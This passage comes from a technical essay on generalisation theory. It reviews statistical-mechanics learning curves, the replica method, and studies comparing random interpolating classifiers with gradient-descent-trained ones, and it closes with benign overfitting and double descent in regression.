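Both guarantees cover the worst student that fits the data, so the improvement from the last column to the one before it comes entirely from knowing how the inputs are distributed. The rest of the reduction, down to the typical error, comes from no longer considering the worst student. In this problem, knowing the distribution accounts for most of the reduction at every ratio in the table, and for all of it once α exceeds 1.448, because no student that generalises badly still fits the data.

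The distribution-free guarantee implies zero error only when it falls below the smallest nonzero error, which is about 0.64/√N, for a student with one wrong weight. This takes on the order of N^(3/2) examples. With 10,000 weights, that is about 1.1 million, compared with about 14,500 from the finer count.

Haussler and colleagues also show that the answer can depend on the true rule. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each rule answers "yes" if every input on its list is 1. If the true rule is always "yes", each example rules out about half of the inputs that could still be on the list. Ten examples leave about one input, and twenty almost certainly leave none. The finite-class bound needs about 1,400 examples to reach the same conclusion. But if the true rule is always "no", the guarantee from counting falls only gradually, even though the VC dimension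 is the same in both cases.

These gains require knowing the distribution of inputs, and the method covers only finite classes of classifiers, or finite approximations to infinite classes. Haussler and colleagues therefore call their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Their bound also loses its sudden drop if even the best student makes a small error. The drop disappeared when they excluded all students close to the teacher, so that the best remaining student had an error above about 1.2%. With noisy inputs, it disappeared once the lowest possible error reached about 2%.

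### Annealed and quenched averages

The calculation so far averages the number of survivors over all training sets. Physicists call this the annealed average, and it can be misleading because a few unusual training sets may supply most of the survivors. Suppose that 99 training sets out of 100 leave 1,000 survivors each, all with an error of 10%, and the last leaves a million with an error of 30%. Pooling all the survivors, as the annealed calculation does, gives an average error of 28%. But a learner has only one training set, so its expected error is the quenched average, which averages the error over the survivors of each training set, then over training sets. In this example, it is 10.2%.

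For the ±1 perceptron, the quenched calculation puts the drop at 1.245 examples per weight, compared with 1.448 in the annealed calculation. Between these ratios, a typical training set rules out every student except the teacher, but rare training sets leave so many others that the average number is still large. The annealed figure is therefore an upper limit on where the drop occurs. Haussler and colleagues report that exhaustive searches with up to 32 weights agree with 1.245.

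The quenched calculation requires the average of ln Z, where Z is the number of survivors. Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, so physicists use the replica method:

1. For a whole number r, Z^r is the number of ways to pick r survivors of the same training set, allowing repeats. These are the replicas.
2. The examples are independent, so the chance that r particular students all survive is the chance that they all get one example right, raised to the power n. That chance depends only on the angles between the students and the teacher.
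3. This gives a formula for the average of Z^r at r = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Physicists then treat r as a continuous quantity and let it shrink to zero, where (Z^r − 1)/r becomes ln Z.

The replica method assumes that a formula derived for whole-number r still holds near r = 0, and that N can go to infinity before r goes to zero instead of afterwards. Many calculations also assume that all pairs of replicas are equally similar. Haussler and colleagues wrote that the method gives exact results when used correctly, but that nobody had rigorously justified exchanging the limits.

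Mathematicians have since confirmed some of the replica method's predictions by other means. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991) proved that the drop occurs for inputs of random +1s and −1s, though the proof needed 2.0821 examples per weight. *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron* (Huang, 2024) supplied the missing half of a proof of a replica prediction about how many random labels such a perceptron can fit, though the result depends on a numerical assumption.

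### Gradual and sudden learning

In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) asked when learning is gradual and when it is sudden. They assumed training involves random noise and called its strength the temperature. The higher the temperature, the more likely training is to output a network with a high training error. At zero temperature, training picks at random among the networks that fit the data perfectly, if any exist.

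They found that the number of examples generally has to grow in proportion to the number of weights to achieve a given reduction in error. With continuous weights and smooth units, the error then falls like a power of 1/α. For example, in a perceptron with continuous weights, the share of students with an error near ε is roughly proportional to ε^N when ε is small, and each of them fits all n examples with probability of about exp(−nε). The product of the two is largest at ε = N/n = 1/α, which gives such a curve. Unlike in the ±1 perceptron, the error doesn't drop suddenly, because there are students at every distance from the teacher, however small.

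Seung and colleagues compared the annealed approximation with the replica results for several perceptrons. The two agreed well when some student could match the teacher perfectly. In an earlier paper, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (1991), they had also simulated perceptrons with discrete weights. The approximations were quantitatively accurate at high temperatures but only qualitatively correct at low ones.

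When no student could match the teacher, the annealed approximation generally predicted the wrong shape for the learning curve. In such problems a higher temperature sometimes lowered the true error, so fitting the training data less closely could help. The training error could also have many minima separated by high barriers, so a training method may get stuck before reaching the networks the theory describes. The simple count is therefore less reliable on real data, where a perfect match is rarely available.

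### Four learning curves

The first direct tests of these ideas used networks small enough to train many times. Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, asked whether the average error of trained networks falls like 1/n, as the VC bound does, or exponentially. They used four tasks:

- majority, where the answer is "yes" if more than half of 50 binary inputs are 1;
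- threshold, where the answer is "yes" if 50 real numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 25;
- majority-XOR, where the answer is "yes" if a binary input disagrees with the majority of 25 others;
- threshold-XOR, where the answer is "yes" if a binary input disagrees with the threshold rule for 25 real numbers.

The networks had no hidden units for the first two tasks and three hidden units for the others. Cohn and Tesauro trained 20 or 40 networks at each sample size, from 40 examples up to 500 or 1,000. They discarded runs that failed to fit the training set and tested the rest on 2,048 new examples.

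The conference version, *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, reports that a curve of the form B/(n + a) fitted the threshold task with an r² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect fit), against 0.943 for an exponential. For threshold-XOR, the values were 0.997 and 0.959. The exponential fitted the binary tasks better, with an r² of 0.982 for majority and 0.994 for majority-XOR, where the B/(n + a) curve reached only 0.940. The evidence for majority-XOR is weaker than the high r² makes it look, because a further test on simulated data did not favour the exponential and part of the curve fell more slowly.

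So two networks with the same number of weights can have learning curves of different shapes, depending only on whether their inputs are binary or real. The pass-mark example had the same contrast between whole-number and real-valued grades. For the two real-valued tasks, the average error was within a constant factor of a worst-case upper bound, so such bounds can be a good guide to typical performance.

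Statistical theories of the time predicted exponential learning curves if there is a gap between zero error and the next lowest error a network can have. Cohn and Tesauro found no evidence of such a gap in the tasks with exponential curves. They suggested that training might instead tend to avoid nearly perfect networks for some reason. If so, the learning curve depends on both the training method and the number of networks at each error level.

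### The share of good classifiers

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *Rethinking Generalisation*, apply the counting argument to any class of classifiers, including infinite ones. Instead of the number of classifiers at each error, they use the distribution of risks ρ(ε), the share of classifiers with true error ε. If some classifiers fit the data perfectly and training is equally likely to pick any of them, the annealed approximation to its average error is

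∫ ε·(1 − ε)^n·ρ(ε) dε / ∫ (1 − ε)^n·ρ(ε) dε

With many examples, only classifiers with small errors remain, so only the shape of ρ near zero matters. Suppose ρ(ε) is proportional to ε^(a−1) there. Replacing (1 − ε)^n with exp(−nε) and substituting u = nε reduces the ratio to a/n, which does not involve the total number of classifiers. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett use the term attunement for how well a class suits a problem, and they measure it by a. A smaller a means a larger share of the classifiers have small errors.

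For classification into ten categories, they use a particular formula for ρ that gives an average error of a/(a + a/9 + n). With n = 1,000 examples, the average error is 9% for a = 100 but 47% for a = 1,000. A class can therefore be rich enough to fit random labels and still have a low typical error on real labels, if good classifiers make up a large enough share of it.

We can check this approximation against the birthday tables. With 20,000 students, nearly all tables have an error close to 50%, and a is about 10,000. The corresponding formula for two labels, a/(2a + n), gives an error of 33% after 10,000 draws. The exact figure, from the original example, is about 30%, so the approximation is slightly too pessimistic, but it correctly predicts that the tables generalise badly.

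For a perceptron with p continuous weights and independent Gaussian inputs, a = p − 1. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives an error of 8.3% for 100 weights and 1.8% for 20. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, the number of those directions replaces p, while the VC dimension stays the same.

The annealed approximation ignores that similar classifiers tend to fit, or fail to fit, the same training sets. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett derive a correction for the perceptron, which lowers the predicted error by about a fifth when there are many examples per weight and brings it closer to the replica result. They conjecture, without proof, that the uncorrected formula generally overestimates the error.

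They believe that good attunement explains the success of deep learning, but they don't measure ρ for a deep network. Measuring it would be hard because a random setting of the weights almost never gives a good classifier, and the formula depends on exactly how rare such settings are. Without that measurement, one could choose a to match almost any learning curve. However, the theory considers what share of the classifiers a network can represent are good, rather than how many it can represent, and this share can differ between natural and random labels.

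### Simple inputs

Most of these calculations assume that the inputs have no structure. The perceptron results require either that all input directions are equally likely or that each coordinate is an independent coin toss. They also require that another perceptron, the teacher, generates the labels without noise. Physicists often average over a random choice of teacher. Engel and Van den Broeck point out in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* that the results then describe performance over a whole class of problems, not on one particular task.

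In their introductory example, the rule is fixed, and a perceptron with 20 inputs learns to tell which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. Its error is small after a few hundred examples, out of about a million possible inputs. The first three digits of each number are enough to answer correctly 15 times out of 16, counting guesses when those digits are equal. The perceptron learns the weights for these digits first. Examples that depend on the last digits are rare, so the remaining errors disappear slowly. According to Marcu and Prügel-Bennett, the perceptron's errors, averaged over 1,000 training sets, are reasonably close to the quenched curve, even though that curve is exact only for infinitely many inputs.

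Nobody can calculate the entropy at each error level this way for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related and no known perceptron supplies the labels. *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime* (Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney, 2020) instead estimates the distribution of errors on real images by sampling classifiers that fit the training data.

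## Does training find a typical classifier or a better one?

Theisen and colleagues sampled interpolating classifiers for real images, beginning with linear ones. Only the direction of the weight vector w matters, so they treated all directions as equally likely. Each training example rules out half of the directions, and the interpolating classifiers are those that remain. Drawing directions at random until one fits could take exponentially long, so they used the LIN-ESS algorithm. It starts from one interpolating w, draws a random vector, finds which points on an ellipse through both fit every example, and moves to one of those points at random.

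The images were 0s and 1s from MNIST, and shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. With 350 training images, nearly all of the 10,000 sampled classifiers reached 95% accuracy on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, about 60% of the classifiers reached 95% accuracy and nearly all reached 92%.

Bad interpolating classifiers still exist. A linear classifier with one weight for each of the 784 pixels can fit another 433 examples, so Theisen and colleagues added artificial examples, built from the training images with their signs reversed. Classifiers trained on the combined set still fitted all 350 real images but had almost 0% accuracy on new images. An error bound that holds for every interpolating classifier must therefore be close to 100% here, although the typical error on MNIST is below 5%.

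They also passed the images through N ReLU units with fixed random weights and sampled only the final linear layer. As N grew in proportion to the number of training images, the errors clustered more tightly around a single value. They conjectured that this happens quite generally.

### Five errors on one task

Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, proved this conjecture for two simple data sources, provided that there are few enough examples per dimension. They showed that all but an exponentially small fraction of interpolating classifiers have nearly the same error. The proof is a rigorous version of the kind of entropy calculation that physicists do with replicas. In one of the data sources, each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The centres of the two clouds lie on opposite sides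 of the origin, each at a distance s from it, so a larger s means a stronger signal.

The table gives errors for large d, with one training example for every ten dimensions, assuming this ratio is low enough for the theorem to apply. Chen and El Alaoui's formulas give the typical error and the lowest error possible from the training data. The other figures come from standard calculations for Gaussian data.

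| Classifier | Error, s = 1 | Error, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst interpolating classifier | 82% | 99% |
| Typical interpolating classifier | 47% | 20% |
| Gradient descent, run until the margin stops widening | 39% | below 0.01% |
| Best possible from the training data | 38% | 0.001% |
| Best possible if the centres are known (Bayes-optimal) | 16% | 0.00003% |

The typical classifier is far better than the worst one, but gradient descent finds one that is better still. Chen and El Alaoui confirmed this in simulations with 3,000 dimensions and s = 1. They tried gradient descent and a convex optimisation method they call a linear program, which fits the training data while staying as close as possible to the average training example. Both methods found better classifiers than the typical one at every sample size tested, from 0.01 to 1 example per dimension. With 300 examples, their formula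 implies that fewer than one interpolating classifier in 10^30 does as well as the one found by gradient descent.

A rough calculation shows why. If we multiply each training input by its label, a classifier gets an example right when its inner product with the signed input is positive. We write α for the number of training examples per dimension.

1. Averaging the signed inputs makes the noise partly cancel while the signal remains. When α is small, the cosine of the angle between this average and the ideal direction is about s√α.
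2. An interpolating classifier only needs a positive product with each signed input. For a typical one, that product is about 0.8 standard deviations above zero, so its cosine with the average is only about 0.8√α.
3. The rest of its direction is random, so its cosine with the ideal direction is about the product of the two, 0.8sα.

For s = 1 and α = 0.1, this gives 0.32 for the average and 0.08 for the typical classifier. (The exact values are 0.30 and 0.07.)

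Gradient descent does better because each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the span of those inputs, whereas a typical interpolating classifier with α = 0.1 has about 90% of its squared length outside that span. This bias in gradient descent is an example of implicit regularisation, which comes from the training procedure rather than an explicit penalty. Its benefit shrinks as α grows, because interpolating classifiers differ less when there are more examples.

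### Are good classifiers abundant or rare?

Theisen and colleagues call good classifiers abundant, whereas Chen and El Alaoui conclude that they are exceedingly rare. They disagree partly about what counts as good. Theisen and colleagues compared typical classifiers with the worst one, while Chen and El Alaoui compared them with the ones that efficient methods find. An error of 20% in the right-hand column of the table is good by the first standard and very poor by the second.

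The rest comes from Theisen and colleagues' assumption that any two signed inputs, scaled to length 1, have the same positive inner product ρ. A random classifier's output on the i-th signed input is then √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·Zᵢ, where Z and the Zᵢ are independent Gaussian variables and Z is the same for all inputs. A classifier is unlikely to fit all n examples unless its Z is large, and a large Z also makes it right about nearly all new examples. The typical error is about (1−ρ)/(nρ), which is 2.6% for 350 examples and ρ = 0.1.

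In Chen and El Alaoui's data source, the inner products average about s²/d and vary randomly by about 1/√d. With 3,000 dimensions and s = 1, the average is 0.0003 and the variation is 0.018, so the inner products are far from equal. The formula for the typical error also requires nρ to grow without limit, but here nρ stays near αs². The assumption can hold only if the centres move further apart as the dimension grows, and in that case the two papers agree that typical classifiers are good.

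The accurate classifiers on MNIST suggest that images of 0s and 1s are closer to this strong-signal case. But the sampling experiment doesn't show how far those classifiers are from the best possible, because nobody knows the Bayes-optimal error for real photographs or digits. In *Beyond Worst-Case Generalization in Modern Machine Learning*, Theisen estimated it by learning an invertible map from a simple distribution to the images, which leaves the Bayes-optimal error unchanged. Some modern networks, but not all, came very close to the estimate.

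### The prior over networks

For a linear classifier, treating all directions as equally likely expresses no preference about which one is right. Drawing a neural network's weights at random does express a preference, because some classifiers correspond to far more settings of the weights than others. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use the name parameter-function map for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Random weights therefore give every function f a prior probability P(f). They found that this probability obeys a limit of roughly

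P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) is an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity based on file compression. To see how such a bias can arise, imagine a network with 1,000 one-bit weights. If a simple function needs only 10 of them to have particular values, one setting in 1,024 produces it. If a complicated function needs 200, only one in 2^200 does.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether the preference for simple functions matters by weakening it with large initial weights. Their networks took seven-bit inputs, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible functions. They trained on 64 inputs and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and one chosen uniformly at random does no better on average than guessing on the test inputs. When the target function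 was simple, networks with small initial weights did much better than guessing, and large initial weights sharply increased the errors. On very complex targets, both did badly.

Even the weakened prior made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was still too small to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. A prior that falls like 2^(−K) cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the prior falls more slowly, most random networks are complex. Stochastic gradient descent did not compensate for the weaker prior. Larger initial weights also raised the test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

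Changing the initial weights affects training as well as the prior, so these comparisons alone can't separate the two effects. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks would be, without using information about the optimiser. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level fit the training data. The predictions matched the main features of the results for both kinds of network.

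### Sampling networks instead of training them

If the prior explains generalisation, a random network that happens to fit the training data should do about as well as a trained one. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) on the task of telling even from odd MNIST digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They trained a network with two hidden layers a million times from different starting weights and recorded its 100 test predictions each time. For comparison, they took a million samples from a Gaussian process that approximates random networks that fit the training data.

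There are about 10^30 ways to label the test images, yet a few dozen labellings accounted for 90% of the results of both methods, and the most common ones were the same for both. The probabilities of these labellings under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random ones. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main reason networks generalise and that the optimiser has a secondary effect. However, the Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Mingard and colleagues mention that other researchers found larger differences when sampling finite networks directly.

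Direct sampling is possible on very small training sets. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew weights uniformly at random until a network fitted every training example, a method they call guess-and-check. They reported that such networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Their explanation, which became known as the volume hypothesis, is that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that do not. If a random draw produces the true function with probability p, guess-and-check needs about 1/p draws, so the finite-class bound applies roughly as if the class had 1/p members.

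The term has several meanings. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use it for the claim that volume is the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces. To test this version, researchers add wrongly labelled examples to the training set and so obtain a network that fits the original data but generalises badly. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, note that volume can explain why ordinary training never produces such networks. But this shows only that training avoids terrible networks. Random sampling could avoid them too and still find networks that generalise worse than trained ones.

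Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check experiment with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, stochastic gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

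The starting scale matters only for gradient descent. Rescaling a layer's weights does not change a ReLU network's predictions, so guess-and-check is unaffected. In gradient descent, large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once the network fits the data. The gradients are then tiny too, and training nearly stops while the margins are still small. The original comparison was therefore between random networks and badly trained ones. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had found. Further training improved nearly all of them, even though they already fitted the data perfectly.

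### More data, smaller gap

Guess-and-check quickly becomes too slow as the training set grows, and Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 by estimating how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. They used networks in which each weight is either +1 or −1, and a method from physics called the Wang-Landau algorithm. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and favours moves to combinations it has visited less often. It adjusts this preference until it visits all combinations about equally often. The preference needed at each combination then gives the relative number of networks there.

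The table compares the most common test error among networks that fit the training data with the average test error after gradient descent, for the simplest of the three architectures.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 71.5% | 41.3% | 68.3% | 41.2% |
| 300 | 33.4% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 23.5% |
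| 600 | 25.0% | 11.5% | 32.7% | 23.6% |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. They suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and found that typical networks that fit the training data often do as well as carefully trained ones.

This is only partly convincing, because the difference between two errors shrinks if both approach zero. On MNIST, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grew in relative terms. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

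The experiment also shows that the advantage doesn't depend on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Gradient descent on the whole training set had a lower average error than the stochastic version in 16 of 18 comparisons.

### When sampling provably fails

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that guess-and-check can be much worse than gradient descent. The task is to recover a matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, where each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. The learner represents its answer as a product of several matrices, which resembles a neural network without inputs. The number of matrices is the depth, and the size of the inner ones is the width.

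As the width grows, the product of random matrices approaches a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. Fitting the measurements then gives no information about the unmeasured part, so guess-and-check does no better on that part than a random draw that ignores the data. But gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the true matrix in a two-layer case if that matrix has low rank (its rows are combinations of a few patterns) and the measurements are suitable.

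Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. If the true matrix also has rank one, guess-and-check improves with depth and eventually recovers it almost perfectly. It generalises here only because the prior matches the target, whereas in the wide case good generalisation comes from gradient descent. In experiments with 5-by-5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict.

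Results for image networks are less consistent. Peleg and Hein found that width helped gradient descent but hardly affected guess-and-check, and that depth tended to hurt both. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, wider networks generally gave better random classifiers, and depth had mixed effects.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives a number of training examples that is enough for a network to generalise when it is chosen at random from those that fit the data. Experiments with networks of two, four and six linear layers were consistent with this result.

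### How much does the optimiser add?

We can roughly estimate how much of a network's generalisation is typical of classifiers that fit the training data, and how much training adds, by comparing the test errors of guessing, a random classifier that fits the training data, and a trained classifier.

| Task | Guessing | Random, fits the data | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, s = 1 | 50% | 47% | 39% |
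| Linear classifier, s = 5 | 50% | 20% | below 0.01% |
| Digits 0 and 7, 16 images | 50% | 17% | 4% |
| Ten digits, 600 images, weights ±1 | 90% | 25% | 11.5% |
| Even and odd digits, 10,000 images | 50% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

In the three neural network experiments, the prior and the training data together account for most of the improvement over guessing. Gradient descent then removes more than half of the remaining errors in the two smaller experiments but none in the largest, which relied on the Gaussian process approximation. In the linear problem with a weak signal, the prior does not favour better solutions, and gradient descent provides most of the improvement. Nobody has randomly sampled networks that fit the training data at close to the size of current models, so gradient descent's share of the improvement at that scale is unknown.

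## What structure in the data makes low error possible?

Most calculations of typical error assume that inputs point in random directions, but photographs and text do not. Similar photographs usually show the same thing, most of the variation among photographs lies in a few directions, and small parts combine into larger ones. Theorists have built simple models of each regularity to find out how much it lowers the error.

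### Two points per dimension

In 1965 Cover counted the labellings that a linear classifier can produce on n points in d dimensions, if its boundary has to pass through the origin:

M(n,d) = 2·[ C(n−1,0) + C(n−1,1) + … + C(n−1,d−1) ]

The proof adds one point at a time, much like the proof of the Sauer-Shelah lemma. A labelling of the first n points can be extended with either label if some boundary that produces it passes through the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so there are M(n,d−1) such labellings. Therefore M(n+1,d) = M(n,d) + M(n,d−1).

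Cover's count divided by 2^n is the fraction of labellings that a linear classifier can produce. It equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads, which is one half when n = 2d. In high dimensions, the fraction falls sharply around this point. With d = 1,000, a linear classifier can produce about 99% of all labellings of 1,900 points, but only 1.5% for 2,100 points. Physicists call this limit of two points per dimension the storage capacity.

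The formula holds for any points in general position, meaning that no d of them are linearly dependent. The count is therefore the same for photographs as for random noise, and it does not depend on how the labels relate to the inputs. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, point out that the logarithm of the count grows like (d−1)·ln n, as does the classical upper limit based on the VC dimension. Knowing the exact count therefore hardly improves the bound.

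### Pairs that must share a label

Two photographs of the same object should get the same label. Rotondo, Pastore and Gherardi (2020), in *Beyond the storage capacity*, counted only admissible labellings, meaning those that respect such constraints. They calculated the VC entropy, the logarithm of the number of labellings that a class produces on inputs from a given distribution, by averaging the number over random inputs before taking the logarithm. In their simplest case, the data are n pairs of points. The two points in a pair must share a label, and the angle between them is the same for every pair, but the pairs point in random directions.

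In two dimensions we can find the average number directly. A linear classifier is a direction w, which we can turn through a full circle.

1. Each pair rules out two opposite arcs of directions, in which the boundary passes between the partners. If the partners are an angle θ apart, a random direction avoids both arcs with probability ψ = 1 − θ/π.
2. Each admissible labelling corresponds to one unbroken stretch of allowed directions, which begins where a forbidden arc ends.
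3. There are 2n forbidden arcs, and the end of each is allowed only if none of the other n − 1 pairs forbids it. This has probability ψ^(n−1).

The average number of admissible labellings is therefore 2n·ψ^(n−1). For partners 18 degrees apart, ψ = 0.9:

| Number of points or pairs | Labellings of single points | Average labellings of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.7 |
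| 50 | 100 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.006 |

The count first rises because more pairs can be labelled in more ways. It then falls because each added pair leaves less room for a boundary that keeps both members of every pair on the same side. By contrast, the classical upper bounds on the VC entropy only increase with n.

In higher dimensions, Rotondo and colleagues use a recurrence like Cover's:

M(n+1,d) = ψ·M(n,d) + M(n,d−1) + (1−ψ)·M(n,d−2)

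We can derive it by adding the two partners one at a time. Adding the first gives M(n,d) + M(n,d−1) labellings. Some of these allow either label for the second partner, so it can always match the first. The rest force the second partner's label, which matches the first's with probability ψ.

*Critical properties of the SAT/UNSAT transitions in the classification problem* (Pastore, 2021) explains the two thresholds at large d as the limits of two different tasks. Above the storage capacity, a linear classifier can no longer produce a typical admissible labelling chosen in advance. Above the higher threshold, it can't produce any admissible labelling, even if we choose the labels. For partners about 73 degrees apart, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.1 and 6.8 pairs per dimension. The higher threshold also exists for single points with random labels if the classifier has to keep every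 point a fixed distance from its boundary.

Rotondo and colleagues suggest that taking such structure into account could substantially improve error bounds. Pastore describes the link between admissible labellings and generalisation as a conjecture. The usual proof doesn't cover it, because the sample determines which classifiers remain in the class. Another problem is that the model leaves out any correct linear rule for the task and all relationships between different pairs. The count falls below one because the pairs point in random directions, and nothing ensures that any linear classifier can respect them all. If the task had a correct linear rule, at least one labelling would always be admissible.

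### Fitting noise without harm

The next models are for regression again, but the squared error is now measured against the correct value instead of the noisy label. In the junk-feature example of Zhou and colleagues, the shortest weight vector that fit the noisy training labels exactly still predicted almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens in general in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. It depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the inputs vary along them.

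Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be these variances. Two effective ranks measure how many directions matter after the first k:

r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, label noise of variance σ² then increases the average error by

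σ²·( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the error from storing the noise in the remaining directions, which is low if there are far more of these directions than examples.

Suppose the inputs have 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.001, and there are 1,000 training examples. Then k* = 10, both terms are about 0.01, and fitting the noise exactly adds only about 2% of the noise variance to the test error. Each training example's component in the weak directions is nearly orthogonal to those of the other examples, so the weights can fit its noise there. A new input is also nearly orthogonal to these components, so the fitted noise barely affects its prediction. With only 2,000 weak directions, the second term would be 0.5.

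The weak directions also shrink the ten important weights, because using weak directions to fit part of the signal makes the whole weight vector shorter. The weak directions have a total variance of 100, so the important weights shrink by about 100/(1,000 + 100), or 9%. This shrinkage vanishes as the data grow only if r₀ becomes small compared with n. Overfitting is therefore benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all tend to zero.

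These conditions are hard to satisfy in infinitely many dimensions with a fixed distribution. If the variances fall like a power of 1/k, possibly with a logarithmic factor, the power must be exactly 1 and the logarithmic factor must be large enough to keep the total variance finite. The conditions are much easier to satisfy in finite dimensions. Even if the main variances fall exponentially, adding a little equal noise in every direction satisfies them, as long as there are many more directions than examples and the added variance is neither too large nor exponentially small.

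"Benign" only means that fitting the noise adds little error. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that the exact fit can be nearly as good as the best-regularised one even when neither learns the target. The theory also assumes that an input's components along the principal directions are independent, which isn't true of real images. Bartlett and colleagues note that this assumption fails even for very wide neural networks that behave like linear models.

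### Double descent

Without many weak directions, fitting noise can be disastrous. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, give exact formulas for a model with N equally important directions. Without regularisation, and with the target scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1, the error after n = αN examples is

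(1 − α) + σ²·α/(1 − α) for α < 1, and σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1

The table shows the error for N = 1,000 and σ² = 0.1, and the error with the best ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared length of the weights).

| Examples | Exact or closest fit | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 900 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 990 | 9.91 | 0.27 |
| 1,100 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

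When there are as many examples as weights, only one set of weights fits the data exactly. It must fit all the noise, and fitting noise in directions that the sample barely covers requires very large weights. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the set with the smallest norm avoids such large values. With more examples, no exact fit is possible and the noise averages out. In this model, the best penalty equals the noise variance and removes the peak in error.

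The peak also appears if we fix the number of examples and increase the number of weights, which is the more familiar form of double descent. Adding weights isn't enough to make the error low after the peak. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 equally strong directions, fitting the noise adds error equal to only 11% of the noise variance, but the predictor learns only a tenth of the target on average. For the error to be low, the target has to lie mainly in a few strong directions, and the many others have to be weak.

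### Learning curves for real images

Canatar and colleagues extended these formulas to kernel regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to each training input, as measured by a function called the kernel. Very wide neural networks trained by gradient descent from suitable starting weights are equivalent to regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel.

A kernel and an input distribution together determine a list of basic patterns, or eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue ηᵢ. Any target that the kernel can represent is a weighted sum of these patterns. If aᵢ is the pattern's contribution to the target's average square, the typical error is

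[ Σ aᵢ·(κ/(κ + nηᵢ))² + σ²·γ ] / (1 − γ), where γ = Σ nηᵢ²/(κ + nηᵢ)²

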